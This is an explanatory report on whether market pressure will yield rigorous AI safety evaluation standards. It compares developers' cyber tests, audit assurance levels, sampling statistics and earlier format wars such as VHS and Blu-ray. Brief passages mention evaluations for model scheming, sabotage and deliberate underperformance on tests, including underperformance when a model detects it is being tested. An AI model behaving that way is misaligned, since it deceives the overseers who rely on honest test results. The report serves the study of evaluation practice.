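# Will Market Pressure Produce Rigorous AI Safety Evaluation Standards? Evidence from Economics and Earlier Standards Wars

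## What a safety evaluation standard is and who wants one

An AI safety evaluation checks whether an AI system, or the company running it, poses a particular danger. For example, the system might break into computers, act against its operators' instructions, or help an amateur make a biological weapon. A safety evaluation standard is a method of evaluation that many parties share, so that a result from one company means the same thing as a result from another.

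Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves. Six companies have nonetheless promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Three of the six are working on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Whether market pressure (what customers, insurers and competitors reward) will bring the industry to one standard, and whether that standard would be any good, are questions for economics.

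### From a single test to an audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new system could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. It tests the system by asking it a hundred laboratory questions and counting the right answers. The score means little until somebody explains how the developer got it.

An evaluation protocol specifies the questions, the number of tries, the tools and time the testers have, who marks the answers, what score counts as dangerous and what the developer must publish. It also specifies the testers' access to the system, which alone can decide the result. The ordinary product may refuse to discuss viruses, and a refusal hides whether the system could answer. For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes versions with minimal safeguards among the things a company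 might give its auditors. Two testers could put the same questions to the same system and reach opposite conclusions because one tested the ordinary product and the other tested a version with minimal safeguards.

A protocol becomes a standard when many parties adopt it, mainly through a formal committee or through market competition. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from Croatia's national standards institute (HZN), defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, approved by a recognized body and intended for "common and repeated use". *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how a standard can also emerge without a vote. Rival companies race to sign up early users, each hoping that enough separate decisions will make its own design the de facto standard, meaning the one that prevails through use. Sometimes no single design wins, as with digital images,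 which still come as JPEG, GIF, PNG and several other formats because each suits different pictures and devices.

Writing a standard is a separate job from checking who meets it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that wants a certificate must go to an outside certifier. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. In this report, "certifier" means any body that examines a product or company and issues a certificate, a rating or an audit opinion.

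An audit covers more than a test. In Brundage and colleagues' usage, a qualified examiner systematically reviews an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, then vouches that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor of an AI company might run the virus questions, but might also check how well the company guards its models against theft, how its staff use unreleased systems, and who decides whether a system is safe enough to sell.

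All of this work can still rest on very little. Auditors can measure a company against the law, against good practice in the industry or against the company's own policies. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An honest auditor could confirm that claim, and the public would be no safer. The worth of a certificate or an audit therefore depends on the standard behind it, and above all on that standard's rigor: the probability that the evaluation catches a danger that is really there. (Rigor is not the only virtue a test needs. A test that failed every system would catch every danger and be useless.)

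### Videotapes and boilers

Two very different things go by the name "standard", and much of the confusion about AI comes from treating them as one.

A compatibility standard is valuable because other people use the same one. A videotape, for example, plays only in a machine of the right format, so a buyer wants whatever format friends and rental shops have, and cares much less about which format that is. Screw threads and internet protocols work the same way. Agreement benefits nearly everybody, yet companies still fight over whose design becomes the standard. According to Farrell and Simcoe, this is partly because the winner may own patents that others must license, have a head start in making the product, or avoid the cost of replacing what it has already sold.

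A quality standard, such as a boiler code, sets how good or how safe a product must be. A boiler manufacturer who uses thicker plate pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to the people who work or live near the boiler.

*A comparative institutional analysis of agreements on product standards* (Costinot, 2008), a study of trade rules, makes the same distinction in different terms. Quality standards are "vertical" because they have a natural order from low to high. Limits on car emissions, for example, can be strict or lax, and laxer limits make cars cheaper to build but the air dirtier. Compatibility standards are "horizontal" because they are alternative means to the same end, like the PAL and NTSC television systems, or 120 and 230 volts for household current, where neither voltage is a stricter standard than the other.

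Costinot's account of buyers is the part most relevant to AI. One car adds almost nothing to total pollution, so each buyer is indifferent between a clean car and a dirty one. The pollution is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Buyers of television sets want a common standard, but car buyers give manufacturers no reason to adopt a strict emissions standard, even though they all breathe the exhaust.

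An AI evaluation protocol has features of both, and part of its value comes from developers using the same one. If two developers follow one protocol, a hospital choosing between their systems can compare the results directly, and an evaluator can use the same tools on both systems. A developer that faces one test instead of six avoids repeated work. ISO expects the same reduction in work when countries recognize each other's test results.

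But protocols also range from lax to strict. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". Near the bottom, auditors take much of the company's information on trust and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the top, they have checked enough to rule out serious deception by the company. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, the first level matched the best existing practice, and Brundage and colleagues thought the top two were not yet feasible. Each higher level takes more money and time and requires the company to reveal more of its secrets to outsiders. Much of the benefit goes to people with no connection to the company, such as the patients of a hospital that an attacker using an AI system fails to shut down.

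*The Economics of Standardization* (Swann 2010), a report for the British government, lists eight purposes of standards, with separate entries for compatibility, measurement, quality and performance, and health and safety. An AI evaluation protocol would have to serve at least the last three of these four at once, and it would also bring some of the benefits of compatibility.

The combination creates a difficulty that videotape never had. A tape format serves its purpose once everybody uses it, but a safety test may still miss the danger. Most of the convenience of a shared test also doesn't depend on how strict it is, because the hospital can compare two scores on a bad test as easily as on a good one.

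### The parties and their interests

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They want an evaluation that finds faults before they cause expensive incidents, and that customers and courts will take seriously. They also have reason to want one that does not delay a release or expose trade secrets. Their interests differ. A developer that already spends heavily on safety can gain from a strict common standard. Without one, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a less careful rival can make similar claims for less money.

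Outside evaluators want access, independence and the freedom to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Evaluators also need clients, and the obvious clients are the companies they evaluate.

Business customers want a short, reliable answer about whether an AI system is safe enough to use, without having to hire their own experts. They also want a defense if the system causes harm, since a company that relied on a recognized audit can argue that it took reasonable care.

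Insurers want a standard because they need verified, comparable data from every developer to tell risky companies from careful ones and set premiums accordingly. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms from their policies altogether because they lack this data. Insurers also have a better reason than most to care about rigor, since they lose money when a bad test misses a danger, but this applies only to losses their policies cover.

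Governments want to know whether companies obey the law and keep their promises, but they seldom carry out audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect private auditors to pay higher salaries and grow faster than a public agency could. As regulators, governments want accurate evaluations, and because they also buy AI systems, they want quick ones too.

The public wants protection from AI systems that many people never chose to use. Polling cited by Brundage and colleagues suggests that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to evaluation by the companies, and even to direct testing by the government. But this preference puts little pressure on the companies, because bystanders can't refuse to sign a contract as a customer can, or refuse to write a policy as an insurer can, and have nothing comparable to withhold.

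Much of this picture of demand comes from people who would like the demand to exist. Staff of organizations that evaluate AI systems, and of a company that insures them, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper's account of why customers and insurers should want rigorous audits is plausible, but it is not evidence that either group is paying for them. The parties' interests suggest broader support for having a single standard than for making it rigorous. Nearly every party gains something from having one standard instead of many, but far fewer lose money if that standard is weak, and the people with the most to lose are not in the market.

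### Two questions, four outcomes

Convergence means that most developers come to use the same protocol, or protocols that the relevant parties accept as equivalent. It helps to ask about convergence and rigor separately, because developers can converge on a good test or a bad one, and a good test can exist without convergence.

| | The test catches most real dangers | The test misses many real dangers |
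|---|---|---|
| **Most parties use one test, or accept each other's** | Blood banks in rich countries screen donations for the same main viruses, and very few infected donations get through. | Alcohol brands' websites ask visitors for a date of birth. A child can type any year. |
| **Parties keep separate tests** | Many countries set a demanding medical exam of their own, and a doctor who moves abroad must often sit a new one. | Cosmetics brands sell "clean" products under their own definitions, and the word guarantees very little. |

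The date-of-birth box illustrates the outcome that worries advocates of AI audits. It costs next to nothing, is nearly the same everywhere, and gives a website something to point to if anyone complains. It is close to the cheapest compliant standard, meaning the least costly protocol that buyers, insurers or the law will still accept. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same danger, that AI auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise". A common weak test may even do more harm than a mix of different weak tests, because the mix at least looks untrustworthy.

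With the medical exams, by contrast, a lack of agreement is expensive but not obviously dangerous. Separate tests can even add protection. Suppose that two protocols each catch 70 percent of dangerous systems and that their misses are independent. Either protocol alone would let through 30 of every 100 dangerous systems, while requiring developers to pass both would let through only 9. The real gain would probably be smaller, because evaluators read the same research and borrow each other's methods, so their protocols would miss many of the same systems. Still, an industry that settled on one protocol early would lose some of this added protection.

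Customers are also likely to learn much sooner whether developers have converged on a standard than whether that standard is rigorous. They can see in a minute whether two developers ran the same evaluation. They may find out whether the evaluation works only when a danger it missed causes harm, which could take years for the rarest and worst dangers.

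## How AI safety evaluations differ today

The leading AI developers test for much the same dangers, mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape human control, but they do so in different ways. Each company describes its approach in a safety framework, a policy that lists the abilities it would consider dangerous and the precautions it would take in response. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card) that describes the tests and the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI models, found thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine companies' frameworks and substantial differences between the policies.

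Evaluations of whether a model can help with cyberattacks are good ones to compare, because developers publish a lot about this danger and a tester can usually tell whether an attack worked.

### The choices in a cyberattack test

Testers have to choose which tasks to give the model. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text, which proves that it got in. In other tests, the model must exploit flaws in real software, such as the Firefox browser, or work its way through a simulated company network. Multiple-choice questions are cheaper but show only what the model knows.

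The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, compares the documents of nine developers. By June 2026, five of them had reported cyber tests as part of a risk assessment, and no two used the same set of tests.

| Developer and model | Main cyber tests | Attempts | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 capture-the-flag challenges; 1,507 known software flaws to reproduce; Firefox | One or ten, depending on the test; five for each type of Firefox crash | No formal decision under its framework; about as capable as the previous model |
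| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Capture-the-flag challenges; known flaws in web software; 15 simulated networks; an open-ended search for flaws in widely used programs | Best of 12 on the challenges; 16 on each network | "High" but not "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 challenges covering four skills; simulated multi-stage attacks | Not listed | Past its alert threshold, below its critical level |
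| Meta, Muse Spark | Capture-the-flag challenges; complex real-world challenges; tricking people | From one to 30, with up to 100 guesses at each hidden text | "Moderate" risk |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Multiple-choice questions; capture-the-flag challenges | Not listed | No risk level |

Z.ai had published a score on one public hacking benchmark but did not present it as evidence about risk. The Institute found no cyber risk tests from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

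Developers also change their own tests from model to model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of its capture-the-flag challenges, which left almost no room to measure improvement. Anthropic reported five benchmarks for the later Claude Opus 5, and only one of them, the Firefox test, is among the three in the table. It makes sense to replace tests that have become too easy, so a standard with a fixed list of tasks would soon be out of date.

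Evaluators also have to choose which version of a model to test. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A rigorous protocol needs to include both, Mythos 5 to assess what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model and Fable 5 to assess whether the public product is safe.

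Effort may matter more than anything else on the list. A model that fails a hacking task may be incapable of it, or its testers may have given it a broken tool or too little time. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". Under METR's (2024) guidance, they separate real failures from spurious ones, which come from the test setup. They fix or work around the spurious failures and try to remove the real ones by training the model further or improving the software around it. They repeat this until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or have dealt with the five most common causes and found that new ones keep appearing, and then they run the final test.

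The simplest form of effort is computing time, which evaluators often measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the longest cyber tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the best models reached about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. On simulated company and industrial networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit.

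AISI used a low cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-run trend because it allows a fair comparison between models, but acknowledged that newer models would do better with more tokens. A common protocol with a low cap would therefore produce comparable scores that understate the danger, and would understate it more with each generation of models.

Thresholds also vary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", its label for a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, but it strengthened its safeguards and, as its *Path to Astra* had announced, initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. Another developer could find the same capabilities in a model and have no equivalent category for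 them.

An evaluation's timing limits what it can show. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It released the model four weeks later. Some testing continues after release. On September 22, OpenAI added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the model's last round of safety tests, although it described the changes in its documents.

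Finally, the developer usually reports the results. Outside groups also run tests, and system cards often include their findings. But for all nine developers, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent expert checking the developer's own tests of dangerous abilities and its interpretation of the results.

### Attempts and their cost

Evaluators can accurately report very different scores for the same model on the same task, depending on how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular break-in on 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That chance rises to 46% with 12 attempts, the number OpenAI used for its capture-the-flag challenges, and to 79% with 30, the most that Meta reported.

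Even careful readers get confused about how scores are calculated. For example, the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's capture-the-flag score in one place as the share of challenges solved within ten attempts, and in another as the success rate of single attempts, averaged over ten.

The 40% figure applies to a criminal who can retry easily and needs to get in only once. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, the 5% figure is closer to the actual risk.

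Whether an evaluation detects an ability depends partly on luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 broke into AISI's simulated company network, which takes 32 steps, in two of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is 20%, a tester who tried once would miss the ability four times out of five, and one who tried ten times would still miss it about one time in nine. But two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

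Showing that something almost never happens is harder still. If testers try 100 times to get past a model's safeguards and never succeed, they can say with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail on less than 3% of attempts, but they can't say much more. Safeguards that failed 3% of the time would withstand all 100 attempts only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In general, zero failures in *n* independent trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

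A failure rate "below 3%" could still be 2%, which would let through about 20 of an attacker's first 1,000 attempts. To support "below 0.1%", the testers would need 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent, so the testers would learn much less from 3,000 rewordings of one request than from 3,000 different requests.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the average attempt with a cap of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI's main suite has 95 cyber tasks. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each task would cost $9,500, and 3,000 attempts at each would cost $2.85 million, excluding the cost of paying people to design the tasks and read the results. A developer that wants to look careful can run fewer attempts, and few customers would notice the difference.

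Better statistics can reduce the cost of evaluations. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, including math and writing, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The savings will probably be smaller for rare dangers, because the software needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

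### The testers and their tools

Several organizations outside the developers have built methods that could become standards, but they measure different things.

METR is best known for estimating how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. It bases these estimates on software tasks that it has also given to people. Anthropic reported outside testing by METR in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. METR has not always wanted to be an auditor. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said it aimed to build protocols for others to use.

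Apollo Research, a safety lab, tests models for scheming, which means pursuing their own aims while hiding them. It tests whether models deceive their users, sabotage work or deliberately do badly on a test. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the older models Apollo compared it with. Because this finding is relative, how reassuring it is depends on how safe those older models were.

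Inspect is software for running evaluations, which AISI released publicly in April 2024. That November, AISI added dozens of ready-made tests, called Inspect Evals. Inspect lets testers give a model tools, hold a long conversation with it and have another model grade its answers. It is the closest thing to a compatibility standard in AI safety evaluation, because testers who use it can easily exchange tasks and results. But they still choose the token cap, the number of attempts and the pass mark themselves, so two testers can run Inspect on the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

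Since December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons has used a test called AILuminate to evaluate finished chatbots. It sends them thousands of prompts about twelve kinds of harm, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons, and grades the answers from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers break the rules. MLCommons has graded systems from several large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. AILuminate comes closest to a single test with one pass mark, but it measures only how a chatbot answers, not what the underlying model can do.

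Businesses can also get certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1, which covers AI agents. A buyer who asks whether a system "passed" could mean any of these.

### How far published results are comparable

The best-documented case of changing methods involves SWE-bench Verified, a programming test made up of 500 real software problems. For a time, nearly every major developer reported a score on it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traced those scores. Its author, a former user of the test, had also written OpenAI's explanation for dropping it.

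Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems, with three tools. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed one tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results over 25 trials, then went back to five trials for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used a subset of 477 problems throughout, and Google apparently used the full set.

Averaging over 25 trials instead of five makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, but dropping problems can change the score. A model that solved 400 problems would score 80% on the full set of 500, but 84% on a set of 477 if it had failed all 23 of the missing problems. New tools or extra reasoning can make a larger difference. The weeks before a launch are chaotic, and a company whose test runs partly fail may report fewer trials and move on, so the author doesn't suspect deliberate manipulation.

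OpenAI had three experts check each problem before it published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes flaws that remained. Customers followed this public test closely, so developers had good reason to make their scores comparable. Safety tests, many of which are secret, are probably worse.

Broader surveys suggest that the problem is general. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. In 96.5% of cases the record lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. For tests in which a model carries out a task in many steps, as in hacking, no record included the test plan or the limits on the model's effort. (Some of these details may exist in documents that the researchers' software didn't capture.)

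Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which different organizations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the 5% cutoff doesn't account for how much scores vary between runs. It may be more worrying that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one source, so there was no other score to check against.

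Safety reporting is patchy. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical information in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical information often in fewer than half. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn of harmful content without specifying how anyone tested for it. The largest developers do better, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all the reports it compared on chemical and biological tests were weak on the conditions of elicitation, which are among the choices that most affect the score.

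### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues are the clearest attempt so far to put evaluations on a scale from lax to strict.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Dangers that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
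| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals; staff interviews; incident records | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; the right to examine any part of the company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
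| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections; hardware checks; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They admit that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. It can also miss some of a model's abilities. A model solved around 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only after the token limit rose above 10 million, so an AAL-1 auditor who used a typical limit could report in good faith that the model couldn't do them.

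The levels rank audits by what the auditor sees and how little the auditor takes on trust, which is not quite the same as rigor. Nobody has measured what share of real dangers an audit at each level would catch. Researchers could estimate this by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the auditors find. AISI has used this approach to compare ten methods of spotting models that deliberately underperform, which is harder when models can detect that they are being tested. Testing whole audits this way would cost more, but it would give buyers and insurers a measured detection rate instead of just an audit level.

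The estimated prices are small for companies that train frontier models, so delay and access are probably the bigger obstacles to stricter audits. An AAL-2 audit takes months. If one had begun the day OpenAI realized Astra might be critically dangerous, the auditors would still have been working when the model went on sale. OpenAI could have brought them in earlier, but they would have spent much of their time examining a model that was still changing.

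## When competing standards converge

Economists explain convergence on a single standard mainly by network effects, which make a standard more valuable to each user as more people use it. If the effect is strong enough, the market tips, meaning that one standard's lead draws in nearly all the remaining users. Before that happens, companies with incompatible technologies may fight for dominance. Shapiro and Varian (1999) call this a standards war in *The Art of Standards Wars*. Only some of these wars end with a single winner.

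### Why expectations can decide the winner

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of network effects. A telephone is useful only if other people have telephones. A popular computer attracts more software, so its owner benefits from the other owners without contacting them. A common car is easier to repair because more mechanics know how to fix it.

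In Katz and Shapiro's model, a product is worth *r* + *v*(*y*ᵉ) to a buyer. The stand-alone benefit, *r*, is what the buyer would pay if nobody else used the product. The network benefit, *v*, depends on *y*ᵉ, the number of users the buyer expects. This benefit starts at zero and rises with each additional expected user, but by a smaller amount each time. Buyers rely on expectations because they choose before they know what everybody else will choose.

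Suppose that two video formats cost the same. Format A has a stand-alone benefit of $10 and format B has one of $12. Each format also gains $1 in value for every 10% of buyers who choose it. A buyer who expects an even split values A at $15 and B at $17, and chooses B. A buyer who expects 80% of people to choose A values A at $18 and B at $14, and chooses A. The two formats are equally attractive when A's expected share is 60%. If everyone expects A to do better than that, everyone chooses A, and the expectation comes true.

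A market won't tip, and both formats will survive, if enough buyers have strong and differing needs. The network benefit in this example can never exceed $10, so a photographer who needs a special feature of B, and therefore values B at $15 more than A, will buy B even if nobody else does.

Katz and Shapiro add sellers to the model, each choosing how much to sell given what its rival sells. The table shows an example with two equally good formats that cost nothing to produce. The keenest buyer gets a stand-alone benefit of $100, the next $99, and so on. The network benefit is $80 with 60 users, $110 with 105 and $125 with 150.

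| Situation | Sales | Price | Sellers' profits | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible formats; buyers expect an even split | 60 and 60 | $60 | $3,600 each | $7,200 |
| Incompatible formats; buyers expect the first to win | 105 and 0 | $105 | $11,025 and $0 | About $5,500 |
| Compatible formats | 75 and 75 | $75 | $5,625 each | $11,250 |

The top two rows differ only in buyers' expectations, yet one seller goes from half the market to all of it. Buyers do best when the formats are compatible, because everyone then belongs to one large network and the sellers still compete. But compatibility would roughly halve the dominant seller's profit. More generally, Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while those with small networks tend to favor it. An evaluator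 whose protocol was already popular would have a similar reason to oppose rules that made a rival's results interchangeable with its own.

### When everyone waits

Users may also stay with an old standard even when they would all prefer a new one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analyzed this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, companies avoid it if they all want to move together and each knows what the others want. The last company will switch once the rest have. The second-to-last knows this and switches too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

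When companies are unsure whether others will switch to a new standard, only the keenest switch at once. Others would follow but won't go first, so they wait. If every company is unwilling to go first, none switches, a result Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

Suppose two AI developers use an old evaluation protocol. Each would gain $10 million if both adopted a new one, but would lose $8 million if it switched alone. If a developer thinks the other will follow with probability *p*, its expected gain from switching first is 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above about 44%. If each puts the chance at 40%, neither switches, even though each would have followed if the other had gone first.

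Talking can help two developers switch standards when both want to, since each has good reason to say so. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can increase inertia when the developers disagree, because one that learns the other is reluctant may give up on a change that would have been worthwhile overall.

The owner of a standard can also break the deadlock. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the problems that other economists attribute to network effects. A company that owns a format can sell players at a loss to early buyers and recover the money later. This works less well for AI evaluation because many methods are free to use, so anyone who paid developers to adopt one could not recover the money through royalties.

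### Three format wars

Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC introduced the rival VHS format a year later. The first Betamax tapes held an hour, too short for most films, while VHS tapes held two. JVC also licensed its format widely, so many manufacturers were soon making and advertising VHS machines. VHS took the lead in the late 1970s, before most households had a video recorder.

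Film rental then strengthened that lead. Shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and new buyers chose VHS because shops had more tapes for it. Few families bought both kinds of recorder, since one cost around $1,000 in the late 1970s. Shapiro and Varian describe the contest as a duel that VHS won, and Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988.

Sony did better in the next format war. Its Blu-ray format and Toshiba's HD DVD, two successors to the DVD, both went on sale in 2006, after talks about a joint format had failed. Sony put a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3, although the console cost over $800 to make and sold for as little as $500. By February 2008, consumers had bought about 10.5 million PlayStation 3s and about a million HD DVD players. Toshiba competed for films instead, and reportedly gave Paramount and DreamWorks Animation $150 million in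 incentives to release theirs only on HD DVD.

Warner Bros., which had been releasing films in both formats, ended the war on January 4, 2008, by announcing that it would drop HD DVD. According to ABC News' *Is HD-DVD Dead?*, that left Toshiba's format with two major studios and Blu-ray with five. Warner had supported both formats to give customers a choice and lower the price of players, as MovieWeb's *Warner Bros. to Release Its High Definition DVD Titles Exclusively on Blu-ray* reports. It had since concluded that having two formats caused "consumer confusion and indifference", according to a statement quoted in TechPowerUp's *Warner Bros. Opts for Blu-ray Exclusivity* (2008).

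Toshiba cut its prices by 40% to 50% within days, but Best Buy, Netflix and Walmart all turned away from HD DVD in February. Toshiba gave up on February 19, less than seven weeks after Warner's announcement. Its president, Atsutoshi Nishida, attributed the decision to Warner's move, according to Stereophile's *Blu-ray the Winner*. Sony's PlayStation had given Blu-ray a lead of about two to one over HD DVD in US disc sales, and Warner's move convinced other companies that the lead would last. Without the PlayStation, Warner might well have chosen differently.

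Winning the format war didn't immediately bring in customers for Blu-ray. Sales of stand-alone players rose by only 2% from February to March 2008. A player cost around $300, while a DVD player that improved the picture of ordinary discs cost about $70, so buyers could agree that Blu-ray was the best new format and still decide they didn't need it.

The modem war of 1997 went differently. Modems connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines. U.S. Robotics sold a modem technology called X2, and Rockwell and Lucent backed an incompatible one called K56Flex. Both had an advertised top speed of 56 kilobits per second, but customers got the higher speed only if their internet provider supported the same technology. This looks like a textbook network effect.

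The market nonetheless stayed split. In *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006) found that internet providers were less likely to adopt a technology if more of their competitors had adopted it. In a hypothetical town with four providers and 1,000 customers, half with X2 modems and half with K56Flex modems, three providers supporting X2 would share 500 customers, or about 167 each, while a fourth supporting K56Flex could have the other 500 to itself. Customers would have benefited from a single technology, but providers wanted to avoid competing directly with each other.

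The rival camps settled in December 1997, and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issued a formal standard in 1998. The standard was a compromise that combined elements of both technologies, according to Farrell and Simcoe, who also cite evidence that the split had led customers to put off buying. In his lecture slides *Standards wars*, Varian (1998) mentions an estimate from the time that the settlement would triple the size of the market.

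The American mobile phone market didn't tip in the 1990s either. Its networks used several incompatible technologies, and Varian's slides list about 5 million users of one, 2.5 million of another and 1 million of a third. But interconnection let customers call people on any network, so they gained little from choosing the most popular technology, and a common standard was much less necessary.

These cases are a small and biased sample. Economists write about dramatic contests more often than about markets where several standards coexist, so these cases probably make tipping look more common than it is.

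### The assets that win standards wars

Shapiro and Varian identify seven assets that help a company win a standards war. The table lists them, following Varian's slides, and adds an example of each and the nearest equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Asset | Example from the format wars | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Control over existing users | Millions of PlayStation 3 owners already had a Blu-ray player | Testers who already write their tasks for AISI's Inspect software |
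| Intellectual property | Owners of disc patents could charge royalties | Secret test questions that others can't use without permission |
| Ability to innovate | VHS manufacturers kept extending recording times | New tasks to replace those that models have solved |
| Moving first | U.S. Robotics tried to establish X2 before its rivals were ready | A long record of past results to compare new models with |
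| Manufacturing ability | Factories could make HD DVDs on adapted DVD equipment | Software and staff that can test many models cheaply |
| Strength in complements, the products that people use with the standard | Sony owned a film studio and released its films on Blu-ray | Ready-made tests and courses for evaluators |
| Reputation | Sony and Toshiba were both familiar names | A government institute's name on a report |

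No single asset is enough. HD DVD was cheaper to manufacture and still lost, and Sony's reputation didn't save Betamax.

Varian adds two tactics and warns of a risk in each. A company can try to sign up users before its rivals do, but rapid technical progress may soon make its product obsolete. This is a serious danger in AI evaluation, where each new model may make the current tests too easy to be useful. A company can also try to convince people that it will win, but customers learn to distrust companies whose announced products arrive late or never.

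An announcement can affect a market even if the product later fails. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the early announcement of DIVX, a short-lived rival to the DVD, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could similarly slow AI evaluation, because a smaller developer might reasonably delay paying for an audit until it knows what the three largest will accept.

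### Network effects in AI evaluation

The network effects in AI evaluation come from shared software, comparable scores, trained evaluators, and reports that many customers accept. Some of these effects are much stronger than others.

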